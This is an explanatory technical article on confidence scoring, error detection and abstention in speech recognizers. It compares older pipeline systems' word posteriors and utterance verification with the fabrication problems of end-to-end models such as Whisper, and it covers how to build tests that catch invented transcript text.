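# Confidence Scores and Abstention in End-to-End Speech Recognizers and Other Generative Systems

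## Pipeline recognizers, end-to-end generators and fabricated text

Automatic speech recognition turns recorded speech into written text. Every recognizer makes errors, so it helps to know where they are likely to be. A *confidence score* is a number meant to be the probability that a word, or a whole output, is correct. *Abstention* means withholding a word, an utterance or an answer, usually because its confidence score is low. Older recognizers, which combined several separate models, supported both. Most current recognizers are single neural networks that generate text one piece at a time. They sometimes produce fluent sentences that nobody spoke, with no reliable sign that this has happened. Networks of the same kind that translate text, read documents and answer questions can fail in much the same way.

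### The two designs

A pipeline recognizer splits the work among separate parts. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, a survey of the field, list four: feature extraction, an acoustic model, a language model and a search. Feature extraction cuts the audio into short frames and reduces each to a list of numbers. The acoustic model scores how well those frames fit a sequence of speech sounds, with a pronunciation dictionary to specify which sounds make up each word. The language model, which engineers train on text alone, scores how plausible the words are as language. The search then compares many word sequences and returns the one with the highest combined score:

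$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W \; p(X \mid W)\,P(W)$$

Here $X$ is the audio and $W$ is a candidate word sequence. The acoustic model and the dictionary supply $p(X \mid W)$, and the language model supplies $P(W)$. Because the two factors are computed separately, an engineer can see when a word was chosen for its high language model score despite matching the sound poorly. The search also produces a word graph, a compact record of the competing sequences, which engineers used to compute confidence scores and derive rules for rejecting an utterance. Because the acoustic model ties each speech sound to particular frames, in order, every word in the output must correspond to a stretch of the recording. A pipeline recognizer can still transcribe a cough as a short word, but a long invented sentence would have to fit the audio frame by frame.

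An end-to-end generator replaces all of this with one network trained on recordings paired with transcripts. *Listen, Attend and Spell* (Chan, Jaitly and colleagues, 2015) describes an early one, in which a "listener" encodes the audio and a "speller" produces the transcript character by character. Its word error rate on a Google voice-search task was 14.1% without a dictionary or language model, against 8.0% for the best conventional system. Word error rate is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In 2023, Prabhavalkar and colleagues called end-to-end models the prominent approach.

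Chorowski and Jaitly (2016), in *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models*, write the probability of a transcript $y$ given audio $x$ as a product over its tokens, which in their system were characters:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the audio and the text so far. The program appends a likely token and repeats until the network produces a token that marks the end. An attention mechanism weighs which parts of the audio are relevant to the next token, but the network learns this correspondence from examples, and a word need not correspond to its own stretch of sound. Each token's single probability also combines the influence of the audio and the earlier text, so "watching" is likely after "thank you for" even if nobody said it.

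Some end-to-end recognizers lack this feedback. Connectionist temporal classification, for instance, labels each audio frame independently of the other labels.

The most studied generator is Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022. Radford, Kim and colleagues, in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on 680,000 hours of audio and matching transcripts from the internet. It processes audio in 30-second windows. They describe its decoder, the part that writes the transcript, as an "audio-conditional language model", and trained it to use the transcript of the preceding window as context. Whisper is no longer the most accurate recognizer, but it is still the most widely used open one. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, counts about 4.6 million downloads a month, against 568,000 for the nearest open rival. Newer recognizers go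 further and have a large language model write the transcript. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes this design, in which a small network connects the language model to a speech encoder, often Whisper's.

### Four kinds of error

A *mishearing* is a wrong word that sounds like what was said, such as "this guy" for "the sky". That example comes from *Out of the Box, into the Clinic* (van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues, 2025), a study that tested recognizers on older Dutch adults talking to a health chatbot. A *fabrication*, which most sources call a hallucination, is output text with no basis in the input. In the study's recordings, Whisper transcribed "gaat wel" ("it's okay") as "bedankt voor het kijken" ("thank you for watching"). *Looping* is when a recognizer wrongly repeats a word or phrase, as in "Welcome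 to Amsterdam to Amsterdam to Amsterdam".

An *omission* is spoken content missing from the transcript. Chorowski and Jaitly give an example from read newspaper text, a sentence beginning "chase is nigeria's registrar and the society is an independent organization". When they added a separate language model and widened the search, the output lost the first clause and began "in the society is". The network itself gave the full, correct transcript a log-probability of −34.5 and the damaged one −19.9, making the damaged one about two million times as probable. An empty transcript scored higher still, at −12.5. The shorter transcripts scored higher partly because each extra token multiplies a transcript's probability by a number below one.

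Radford and colleagues saw all four kinds of error in Whisper. Larger versions confused similar-sounding words steadily less often, but loops, missing opening or closing words, and fabrications were harder to reduce.

One transcript can contain several errors. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a speaker who said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper wrote "Take the bread and add butter", which is roughly a mishearing, and then continued with a recipe: "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter."

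A reader without the audio can often repair a mishearing. Koenecke and colleagues point out that a reader who sees "orchestra violence" can work out that the speaker said "orchestra violins", because the wrong word sounds like the right one and doesn't fit the sentence. The fabricated recipe has no such clue, since it is grammatical, suits the topic and follows a nearly accurate passage. The speaker would spot it at once, and van Dijk and colleagues expect a chatbot user to lose trust faster over a fabrication than over a mishearing. Someone reading the transcript a month later would find the error much harder to notice.

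Word error rate does not distinguish invented words from misheard ones either, because it counts both the same way. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, compared over 20 recognizers and found that a recognizer with a low word error rate can still produce dangerous fabrications, while some with high rates fabricate little.

### The *Careless Whisper* study

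Koenecke and colleagues made the problem widely known. They used recordings from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with a control group and with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Participants talked about their lives, retold fairy tales and described pictures. The sample contained nearly 40 hours of English speech from 437 people, in 13,140 segments of about ten seconds each.

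The researchers ran every segment through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Because fabrications tended to change between runs, the researchers selected segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and contained more text than the speaker had said, then checked these by hand. They confirmed invented phrases or sentences in 187 segments, or 1.4%. At that rate, an hour of similar interviews would contain four or five invented passages. The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses fabrications that were identical in both runs.

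The 187 segments produced 312 transcripts with fabrications, which the researchers coded for harm:

- 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or demographic stereotypes. In one, a speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he "killed a number of people".
- 13% contained inaccurate associations, such as made-up names, family relationships or illnesses.
- 8% contained false authority, such as a video presenter's thanks to viewers or an invented website.

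Some transcripts fell into more than one group, and 38% fell into at least one. The rest included loops and harmless padding.

Whisper fabricated text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. The gap remained (1.8% against 1.1%) when the researchers compared speakers matched on age, education and other characteristics. They suspected that pauses caused the difference. Non-vocal stretches made up 41% of the recordings of speakers with aphasia and 15% of the control recordings, and a regression linked a larger non-vocal share to more fabrication. The link is modest, however. Within the aphasia group, segments with fabrications were 42.4% non-vocal and segments without them were 40.6% non-vocal. In the regression, an increase in the non-vocal share from 15% to 41% raises the estimated odds of a fabrication by a little under a third. Pauses probably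 explain part of the gap, but other causes are possible.

Koenecke and colleagues selected the 187 segments because Whisper had failed on them. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced no comparable fabrications on the same segments, and the researchers concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. However, the test cannot show how often the other services fabricated text on segments that were hard for them.

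A rerun in December 2023 produced fabrications in only 12 of the 187 segments. Chance alone would not produce so large a drop, since the published counts imply that 125 of the segments had produced fabrications in both earlier runs. The researchers attributed the drop to an update to Whisper in late November.

### What later recognizers changed

Recognizers from developers other than OpenAI also fabricate text. In *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked seven leading recognizers on difficult clips from company earnings calls and found that all seven, including three from NVIDIA, fabricated text.

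OpenAI's *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) reports that a December 2025 transcription model from the company produced about 90% fewer fabrications than the second version of Whisper in an internal test with background noise and silence. The post does not give an absolute rate. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* reports a word error rate of 3.31% for a later OpenAI model, an improvement of 0.7 percentage points, but this figure does not show how often the model fabricates text.

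How often a current recognizer fabricates text depends heavily on the audio. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) tested six recent recognizers built on language models, and *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested two on parliamentary speech and on noisier telephone calls. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) used noise recordings for which the correct output is empty, and Zolkepli did the same with 42 clips of room tone.

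| Source | Recognizers | Audio | Outputs with fabricated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* | six built on language models | English benchmarks | 0.007–0.014% |
| *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* | the same six | speech that switches language | 0.3–1.8% |
| *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* | Qwen2-Audio, Voxtral-3B | telephone calls | up to 20% |
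| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR, FunASR | noise only | 25–29% |
| Zolkepli | Whisper large-v3 | room tone | 61.9% |

The sources define fabrication differently, and Zolkepli switched off one of Whisper's safeguards, so the rows can't be used to rank the recognizers. Versions of Qwen3-ASR appear in two of the tests, with fabrication rates of 0.014% on English benchmarks and 25.2% on noise. A buyer who looked only at the benchmark result would wrongly conclude that fabrication was no longer a problem.

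Training a recognizer to output nothing when no one is speaking can also make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training data. It wrote words on 16.7% of the room-tone clips, far fewer than the original large-v3, but it recovered only 41.1% of the phrases that people had spoken, compared with 69.8% for large-v3.

### Calibration and discrimination

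If a confidence score flagged fabricated text, a recognizer could withhold that text and keep the rest. How useful a score is for this depends on two separate properties.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. If a recognizer is calibrated, 80% of the words it scores 0.8 are correct. *Discrimination* is how well the score ranks correct items above incorrect ones, regardless of its scale. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve), which for a fabrication detector is the probability that it scores a random fabricated item as more suspect than a random non-fabricated one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

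A score can have either property without the other. Suppose a recognizer gets 90% of words right and scores every word 0.9. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but they can't be used to find errors because any threshold flags either every word or none. Now suppose a recognizer with the same accuracy scores every correct word 0.55 and every wrong word 0.50. These scores are poorly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.52 separates all the errors from the correct words. Rescaling 0.55 to 1 and 0.50 to 0 would fix the calibration too, whereas no rescaling would help find the first recognizer's errors, because all its words have the same score.

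Discrimination also depends on which errors are in the test set. A score might be low for mishearings, because two similar words fit the same sound, but high for fabrications, because each word follows naturally from the one before. Such a score would appear to discriminate very well on a test set made up mostly of mishearings.

### Levels of abstention

A recognizer can abstain on a single word, for example by printing "[inaudible]" in its place. This suits a mishearing because it keeps the surrounding words. A recognizer can also abstain on a whole utterance, as when a telephone system rejects what a caller said and asks for a repeat. Many of the fabrications that Koenecke and colleagues found fit neither method well, because Whisper added an invented sentence to an accurate one. Rejecting the utterance discards the accurate sentence too, and marking single words catches the whole invented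 sentence only if every word in it has a low score.

Speech language models take audio as input and can answer questions about it, so they can also abstain by declining to answer. If a caller never mentions a dosage, the model should decline to answer "What dose did the caller take?", even if it recognized every word correctly.

At each level, abstaining risks *over-refusal*, which is abstention on an input the system could have handled correctly. *Coverage* is the share of inputs on which the system does not abstain. Empty output makes abstentions harder to count, because an empty transcript is correct for a silent recording but an omission for a recording of quiet speech. A reader cannot tell the two apart unless the system marks what it has withheld.

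## How pipeline recognizers scored words and rejected utterances

A pipeline recognizer's search picks the sentence with the highest product of acoustic score and language model score. The product ranks sentences, but it does not give the probability that a sentence is right. Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

$$P(W \mid X) = \frac{p(X \mid W)\,P(W)}{p(X)}$$

The left side is the probability of the words $W$ given the audio $X$, which is what a confidence score should estimate. The denominator, $p(X)$, is the probability of the audio, whatever the speaker said. It is the same for every candidate sentence, so it does not affect which one the recognizer chooses. Williams and Renals pointed out in *Confidence Measures from Local Posterior Probability Estimates* (1999) that leaving out $p(X)$ also saves a lot of computation.

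Without the denominator, however, scores from different recordings are not comparable. A noisy telephone line lowers $p(X \mid W)$ for every candidate, so a correct sentence on a noisy line can score far below a wrong sentence on a clear one. A fixed threshold between those two raw scores would reject the correct sentence and accept the wrong one.

Engineers restored the denominator in two main ways. They added up the scores of the competing sentences in the word graph, or they compared each word's score with the score from a separate model of speech in general.

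### Word posteriors from a word graph

The scores of all the sentences in a word graph add up to an estimate of $p(X)$, and each sentence's share of the sum estimates its probability. A word's probability, called its *word posterior*, is the combined share of all the sentences that contain the word at that point.

Suppose someone phones an airline and the graph contains three sentences:

| Sentence | Scaled score | Share of total |
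|---|---|---|
| fly to Boston | 6 | 0.6 |
| fly to Austin | 3 | 0.3 |
| fly two Austin | 1 | 0.1 |

All three begin with "fly", so "fly" has a posterior of 1.0. "To" has 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, "Boston" has 0.6, and "Austin" has 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. A booking system could rely on "fly to" and ask the caller to confirm the city.

Real graphs contain too many sentences to list. With two choices at each of 20 positions, a graph needs only 40 edges (an edge is one word with a start and an end time) but contains over a million paths. The forward-backward algorithm computes the same sums without listing the paths. A forward pass gives each node, or junction between edges, a total $\alpha$, the summed score of all partial paths from the start of the graph to that node. A backward pass gives it a total $\beta$ for all partial paths from there to the end. For an edge $e$ that runs from node $a$ to node $b$ and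 has score $s(e)$, the posterior is

$$P(e \mid X) = \frac{\alpha(a)\, s(e)\, \beta(b)}{\alpha(\text{end})}$$

The denominator is the total score of all complete paths. In the airline example, let "fly" score 1, "to" 3 and "two" 1. After "to", let "Boston" score 2 and "Austin" 1, and after "two", let "Austin" score 1. Multiplying along each path gives 6, 3 and 1, as in the table, for a total of 10. For "to", the forward total is 1, the word's own score is 3, and the backward total is 2 + 1 = 3. Their product is 9, and dividing by 10 gives 0.9.

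The scores in the table are scaled because raw acoustic scores would give useless posteriors. An acoustic model treats successive frames, typically a hundredth of a second apart, as independent evidence. Neighbouring frames sound almost the same, so the model counts the same evidence many times, and small differences between sentences grow into enormous ratios between their scores. Engineers corrected for this by raising the scores to a power below one. If the power in the example was one tenth, the raw scores were about 60 million, 59,000 and 1, and would have given "Boston" a posterior of 0.999. Scaling doesn't change the ranking of the sentences, but without it almost every word in the winning sentence gets a posterior near 1, whether it is right or wrong.

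A graph often contains the same word several times, with start and end times that differ by a few hundredths of a second, which splits the word's posterior across several edges. Suppose "Boston" has two edges, with posteriors of 0.35 and 0.25, while both "Austin" sentences use the same times. Each "Boston" edge then scores below the 0.4 for "Austin", although "Boston" is still the more probable word. To correct this, the program adds up the posteriors of all edges that carry the same word and cover a given frame. It does this for every frame and takes the highest sum as the word's confidence, which is 0.6 for "Boston". The sum can never exceed 1, because each path passes through only one edge at any moment.

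### How well word posteriors found errors

*Confidence Measures for Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition* (Wessel, Schlüter and colleagues, 2001) tested word posteriors on five corpora: Dutch enquiries about train travel, German conversations about appointments, two sets of English business news read aloud, and American broadcast news. It applied a threshold to the posteriors to label each recognized word right or wrong, and measured the *confidence error rate*, the share of words labeled incorrectly. The baseline labels every word right, so its confidence error rate is the share of recognized words that are wrong.

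Posteriors for single edges barely improved on the baseline. Pooled posteriors reduced the confidence error rate by 19% to 35%, depending on the corpus, and beat every other measure in the comparison. If 20% of a recognizer's words are wrong, a 35% reduction still leaves 13% of words with the wrong label.

The researchers also computed posteriors from a list of the best sentences instead of a graph. The arithmetic is the same, but the listed sentences tend to differ in only a word or two. If every sentence contains the same wrong word, that word gets a posterior of 1.0. A graph stores far more alternatives in the same space, so it is more likely to include a competing word that lowers the wrong word's score.

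Posteriors from sentence lists were still useful when nothing better was available. In *Neural-Network Based Measures of Confidence for Word Recognition* (1997), Weintraub, Beaufays and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict from 13 features of each word whether the word was right. The features included acoustic scores, language model scores and the number of speech sounds in the word. They tested the network on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations so hard for recognizers of the time that 48.9% of the recognized words were wrong, which was therefore the error rate of labelling every word right. A posterior from the sentence list reduced this rate to 31.4% on its own, and all 13 features together reduced it to 27.7%.

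The network's scores were also well calibrated and covered most of the range from 0 to 1, but more than a quarter of the words still got the wrong label. Weintraub and colleagues found that the scores of correctly and incorrectly recognized words overlapped heavily, even for their best features.

Engineers often simplified a word graph into a *confusion network*, which groups competing edges into a row of slots. For the airline call, the slots would be "fly" (1.0); "to" (0.9) or "two" (0.1); and "Boston" (0.6) or "Austin" (0.4). A slot can also include the option that there was no word. A program can use this format to look up the alternatives to each doubtful word.

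It can also change the transcript. Suppose the three sentences had shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. "Fly to Boston" would still be the most probable sentence, but "Austin" would have a posterior of 0.6. Taking the best word from each slot gives "fly to Austin", which has fewer expected word errors.

### Filler models and likelihood ratios

A word posterior is meaningful only if the right word is in the graph. Callers cough, talk to someone else in the room and use words missing from the dictionary. Every path in the graph is then wrong, but the posteriors still add up to 1, and one wrong word can have a posterior close to 1. To catch such cases, engineers needed an estimate of $p(X)$ that did not depend on the vocabulary.

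Engineers train a *filler model*, also called a garbage model, on speech in general, so it fits most speech moderately well but fits a vocabulary word less well than that word's own model does. During the search, the recognizer compares the filler model with the vocabulary words. If the filler model fits a stretch of audio best, the recognizer treats that stretch as outside its vocabulary. *Utterance Verification based on the Likelihood Distance to Alternative Paths* (Bouwman and Boves, 2002) describes a Dutch directory-enquiry recognizer with three garbage "words". These repeated a general speech model 3, 6 and 11 times, so together they could match unknown material of different lengths.

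*Utterance verification* applies a similar comparison as a statistical test. In 1996, Lleida and Rose, in *Likelihood Ratio Decoding and Confidence Measures for Continuous Speech Recognition*, computed a ratio for the stretch of audio $x$ behind each speech sound:

$$LR(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{target model})}{p(x \mid \text{alternative model})}$$

The target model represents the sound as people say it. The alternative model is a weighted sum of two others. One is a background model of all speech, which all the sounds share. Line noise lowers both its score and the target model's, so the effect largely cancels out. The other is an "imposter" model, which the researchers trained separately for each sound on audio that the recognizer had mistaken for that sound. The system accepts a word if its combined ratio is above a threshold.

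A word's score depends on how the ratios for its sounds are averaged. If a word has three sounds with ratios of 8, 8 and 0.125, the arithmetic mean is 5.4 despite the one bad match, while the geometric mean is 2. Lleida and Rose found that the geometric mean was better at separating correct words from incorrect ones. When they first compressed each ratio to between 0 and 1, so that no extreme value could dominate, the two means performed about equally well.

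They also combined recognition and verification in one pass. Verification usually ran as a second pass, using the recognizer's word boundaries even when those were wrong. The one-pass version searched directly for the word sequence with the highest ratio, and it made fewer errors than two passes at every threshold.

The test data came from a telephone service that told callers which films were showing nearby. The service had a 570-word vocabulary and a fixed grammar of expected sentences, but 275 of the 752 test utterances did not fit the grammar. Training the target and alternative models to separate the ratios of correct words from those of incorrect words improved performance by more than 40% on sentences that fitted the grammar, but by a little over 15% on the others, where verification was needed most.

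### Rejecting noise and wrong answers

Yao (1998), in *Utterance Verification in Large Vocabulary Spoken Language Understanding System*, ran the test closest to today's problem of fabricated text. The recognizer served an AT&T telephone system that asked callers "How may I help you?" Yao gave it 784 recordings that contained only noise, silence or other non-speech sounds, and it produced words for 543 of them (69%). Zolkepli measured a similar rate, 61.9%, for Whisper on a different set of recordings, which contained room tone.

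However, they had a score that flagged most of these outputs. Yao averaged the likelihood-ratio scores of the words in each output and compared the 543 noise recordings with 1,000 real utterances. The *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the share of real utterances rejected equals the share of noise accepted, was 9.7%. At that threshold, the system would have accepted about 53 of the original 784 noise recordings and asked about 97 of the 1,000 real callers to repeat themselves.

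Noise is a relatively easy case because it doesn't closely resemble any speech sound. When Yao used the scores to find wrong words in real speech, the equal error rate was 21.7%, more than twice as high. Longer units were sometimes easier to judge. The recognizer wrote "credit card" 140 times in the test data and was right only 66 times. Scoring the phrase as a whole gave an equal error rate of 12.2%, compared with 14.3% for "credit" and 18.8% for "card". Scoring "to call" as a phrase improved the results for "to" but made those for "call" worse.

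A likelihood ratio is not a probability, so Yao converted the scores to probabilities by counting how often words with similar scores were correct. In the training data, the word "my" received a score between 0.4 and 0.5 in 220 cases and was correct in 97 of them, so a later "my" with a score in that range got a probability of 0.44. The conversion made the scores easier for the rest of the system to use, but hardly better at separating correct words from errors. The equal error rate fell from 21.7% to 21.1%.

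Bouwman and Boves's recognizer had a narrower task, identifying one of 2,369 Dutch city names or the phrase "I don't know". It was wrong on 14.4% of utterances. They argued that a single score could not catch every error, because errors have different causes. If the caller names a city in the vocabulary and the recognizer picks a similar name, the runner-up should score almost as high as the winner. If the caller says something outside the vocabulary, the runner-up may be far behind, but an unrestricted string of speech sounds will fit the audio much better than any city name.

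They measured both distances, along with two simpler cues, and trained a decision tree to accept or reject each result. The tree accepted 31.3% of the errors and rejected 5.6% of the correct results. In 1,000 calls, the recognizer would make 144 errors, and the tree would reject 99 of them. It would also reject 48 correct results, so about a third of its rejections would be unnecessary. The best weighted sum of the same four cues rejected fewer correct results, about 3%, but accepted 54% of the errors.

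### Phone posteriors and a single threshold

Verification with dedicated models takes extra training and computation. A method that needs less of both uses the probabilities of individual speech sounds, or phones. Rivlin, Cohen and colleagues (1996), in *A Phone-Dependent Confidence Measure for Utterance Rejection*, computed the probability of the recognized phone at each frame, given the audio, and averaged these probabilities over the utterance. Because all words are built from the same small set of phones, one threshold could serve for any word sequence, including words the engineers had never tested.

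On recordings of spoken company names, this method rejected utterances about as well as a common filler-model system, in some cases with less computation. It did so only when the researchers averaged the frame scores within each phone and then across phones. It performed substantially worse when every frame counted equally. A long vowel fills many more frames than a short consonant, so equal weighting can hide a mismatched consonant.

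Williams and Renals compared several measures of this kind. Their recognizer used a neural network that produced phone probabilities directly, so the scores took almost no extra computation. They also tested a simple measure that counted the competing words at each moment in the word graph. The chosen word was more likely to be right when it had fewer competitors. The table shows the AUC for four of the measures in separating right words from wrong ones.

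| Measure | Read business news | Broadcast news |
|---|---|---|
| Number of competitors in the word graph | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Average phone probability | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Phone score relative to the best-scoring phones | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Spread of probability across all phones | 0.61 | 0.66 |

The third measure uses the average score of the best phones at each frame in place of a filler model, so it needs no extra training. It did slightly worse than the plain phone probability. The last measure did worst because it depends only on the audio. It can identify a noisy passage, but its value is the same whichever word the recognizer chooses.

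### Accepting, confirming and rejecting in dialogue

Telephone systems went ahead when these scores were high and asked the caller to try again when they were low. For scores in between, they could ask a question such as "Did you say Boston?" Confirming takes a few seconds, but it lets the caller correct an error before the system acts on it.

By 2004, this behaviour was part of a web standard, the W3C's VoiceXML 2.0, a language for writing telephone services. VoiceXML gives each recognized utterance a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence is below a threshold, 0.5 by default, it rejects the result and triggers a "nomatch" event. With that default, an example in the standard would reject results below 0.5, send the caller to a confirmation step for results from 0.5 up to 0.7, and go straight to the main menu for results of 0.7 or above.

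The standard has a separate event, "noinput", for a caller who says nothing. Its sample message for silence is "I didn't hear anything, please try again", and its sample message for speech the system failed to understand is "I heard something, but it wasn't a known city". A reader of an empty transcript might confuse the two cases. Under the standard, the system also counts these events, so a developer can write different responses for the first and third failures.

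The standard leaves the exact meaning of the confidence value to each platform. A score of 0.5 might correspond to 80% accuracy on one vendor's recognizer and 40% on another's. The same application code would then behave differently on the two recognizers.

If the scores are true probabilities, the costs of the two possible mistakes determine the threshold. Let $p$ be the probability that the result is correct, $C_m$ the cost of accepting a wrong result, and $C_r$ the cost of rejecting a correct one. Accepting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_m$, and rejecting has an expected cost of $p\,C_r$. The system should accept when

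$$p > \frac{C_m}{C_m + C_r}$$

If a misunderstanding and a needless rejection are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Some designers assumed that a misunderstanding was twice as bad, because the caller has to notice it and then take at least one turn to correct it. That assumption raises the threshold to 0.67.

Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*, instead estimated from data how much harm errors did. They used regression to relate the errors in past conversations with a conference room booking system to whether the caller had succeeded. They fitted the estimates separately for different points in the dialogue and set a rejection threshold for each. The estimates matched what they had expected from experience with the system. For instance, a wrong date may ruin a booking, while a misunderstood request for help is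 easy to correct.

Better thresholds could not make up for poor discrimination. One caller to the booking system said "next Thursday noon to two", and the recognizer returned "next day one to" with a confidence of 0.11. Another asked for a room that would hold forty people, with a network connection and a projector. The recognizer garbled part of the sentence but got the room size and the equipment right, with a confidence of 0.14. The system rejected both results, although it could have used the second.

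### Errors the scores missed

Williams and Renals added together the wrong words a system accepted and the correct words it rejected. On read business news, accepting every word meant that 15.4% of decisions were mistakes, and no threshold on any of their confidence measures reduced the total. On broadcast news, rejecting about 10% of words worked best and reduced the total by 11.6%.

Rejection helped less than one might expect from an AUC of 0.78 because correct words in the business news outnumbered wrong ones by about 5.5 to 1. It therefore helps only if the threshold removes wrong words at more than 5.5 times the rate of correct ones. This ratio must be much higher for rarer errors. At the 1.4% fabrication rate that Koenecke and colleagues found in Whisper, a detector would have to flag fabricated segments at about 70 times the rate of sound ones, if missing a fabricated segment is as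 bad as flagging a sound one.

A correct word could score poorly if the speaker's pronunciation differed from the one in the dictionary. In one recording, the speaker said "funds" without sounding the "d", as most people do, but the dictionary entry included it. The recognizer chose the right word and gave it an average phone log-probability of −1.53. Without the "d", the score would have been −0.16. In another recording, the speaker said "Bedouin", which was missing from the vocabulary, and the recognizer wrote "better one" with a higher score of −1.35. Any threshold that rejected "better one" would therefore have rejected "funds" as well. Non-speech sounds caused much larger mismatches. Williams and Renals said this was why rejection helped on broadcast news, which had music and background noise, but not on clean speech.

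Engineers also had to tune the scores carefully on recordings they had not used for training, choosing the power for scaling the acoustic scores, the weights of the alternative models and the threshold. Yao found that moving the threshold by 0.05 from its best value increased the average error by about a tenth, and moving it by 0.1 increased it by nearly a third. Repeatedly training the verification models kept improving results on the training data, but results on new data stopped improving after three rounds. Yao had no spare recordings for the table that converted scores to probabilities, and had to build it from the models' training data.

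Word scores could not reveal omissions, because a missing word has no score. If a caller says "not to Boston" and the recognizer drops the "not", both remaining words can correctly receive high scores, since the caller did say them.

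## Building a test that shows whether a score catches fabrications

Researchers tested the confidence scores of pipeline recognizers mainly on how well they predicted whether each recognized word was right. End-to-end generators need a stricter test, because "wrong word" covers both mishearings and fabrications. If a test set contains 1,000 misheard words and 50 invented ones, a score that flags 800 of the misheard words and none of the invented ones still catches 76% of all wrong words.

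Word error rate counts fabrications and other errors alike, so it cannot replace a test of whether a score catches fabrications. Whisper large-v3 had almost the same word error rate on Supreme Court recordings (18.8%) as on medical dialogues (19.2%), but Atwany and colleagues found fabrications in 15.4% of the court clips and only 4.5% of the medical ones.

### Labelling by listening

The HALAS dataset, which Barański and colleagues published in June 2026, is a good model for such a test because people labelled it by listening to the audio. The researchers started with Earnings-22, which contains 119 hours of English-language earnings calls with speakers from 27 countries, cut into 57,390 segments. They ran seven recognizers on every segment and measured disagreement as the average word error rate between pairs of transcripts. Wide disagreement suggests difficult audio, so they sent the segments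 where it was highest to annotators.

Ten paid annotators marked every word or phrase that had "no phonetic correspondence with the content of the audio signal". They set aside clips that had no speech, several people talking at once or mostly foreign speech. They ignored the transcripts supplied with Earnings-22, which they often found to be wrong. Two annotators worked on each clip independently, and a third settled disagreements and corrected the reference transcript. The dataset has 3,611 clips, each with seven labelled transcripts.

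The first two annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators each marked a random 31% of transcripts, they would agree on 57% of all transcripts. At that level of chance agreement, a kappa of 0.87 corresponds to agreement on about 94%.

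| Recognizer | Clips with fabricated text | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.8% | 74.2% |
| Parakeet-TDT v2 | 33.7% | 42.9% |
| Canary-1B | 33.6% | 48.5% |
| Canary-1B-Flash | 30.4% | 110.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 Turbo | 29.4% | 37.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.8% | 31.5% |
| CrisperWhisper | 21.4% | 41.1% |

Canary-1B-Flash had more than twice the word error rate of Canary-1B but fabricated text on slightly fewer clips. Word error rates for individual clips also overlapped heavily between transcripts with and without fabrications. Some transcripts with fabrications had a rate of only 6.25%, or one error in sixteen words, while many with much higher rates contained no fabrication.

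Most of the fabrications were short. On average, a recognizer's ten most common invented phrases, such as "you", "thank you" and "okay", made up 55% of its fabrications. But when Barański and colleagues had a language model grade the fabrications, it rated more than a quarter as severe even for the recognizers with the mildest errors. A test that only counts clips with fabrications gives an invented "okay" the same weight as an invented sentence.

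The researchers chose clips on which the recognizers disagreed, so the percentages in the table don't measure how often fabrications occur in Earnings-22 as a whole. Whisper large-v3 fabricated text on 858 clips, which is 1.5% of the dataset's 57,390 segments. Its true rate is therefore at least 1.5% and probably far below 23.8%. The selection method can also miss fabrications that several recognizers share. If all seven transcribe a cough as "thank you", they agree, so the clip never reaches an annotator.

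### Cheaper labels and what they miss

Listening is slow, so most researchers derive labels by comparing each transcript with a reference. Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models*, introduced a benchmark called SHALLOW that gives each transcript four scores. The lexical score counts inserted, substituted and deleted words:

$$LF = 0.5\,r_i + 0.3\,r_s + 0.2\,r_d$$

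The three $r$ terms are the shares of inserted, substituted and deleted words, and a special case covers output consisting only of insertions. The phonetic score measures how different the two texts sound, the morphological score covers grammar and sentence structure, and the semantic score estimates the change in meaning. Across twelve recognizers, the four scores rose and fell together when word error rates were between 10% and 30%. At rates of 50% or more, some pairs were unrelated or moved in opposite directions, so one score cannot replace the others on difficult audio.

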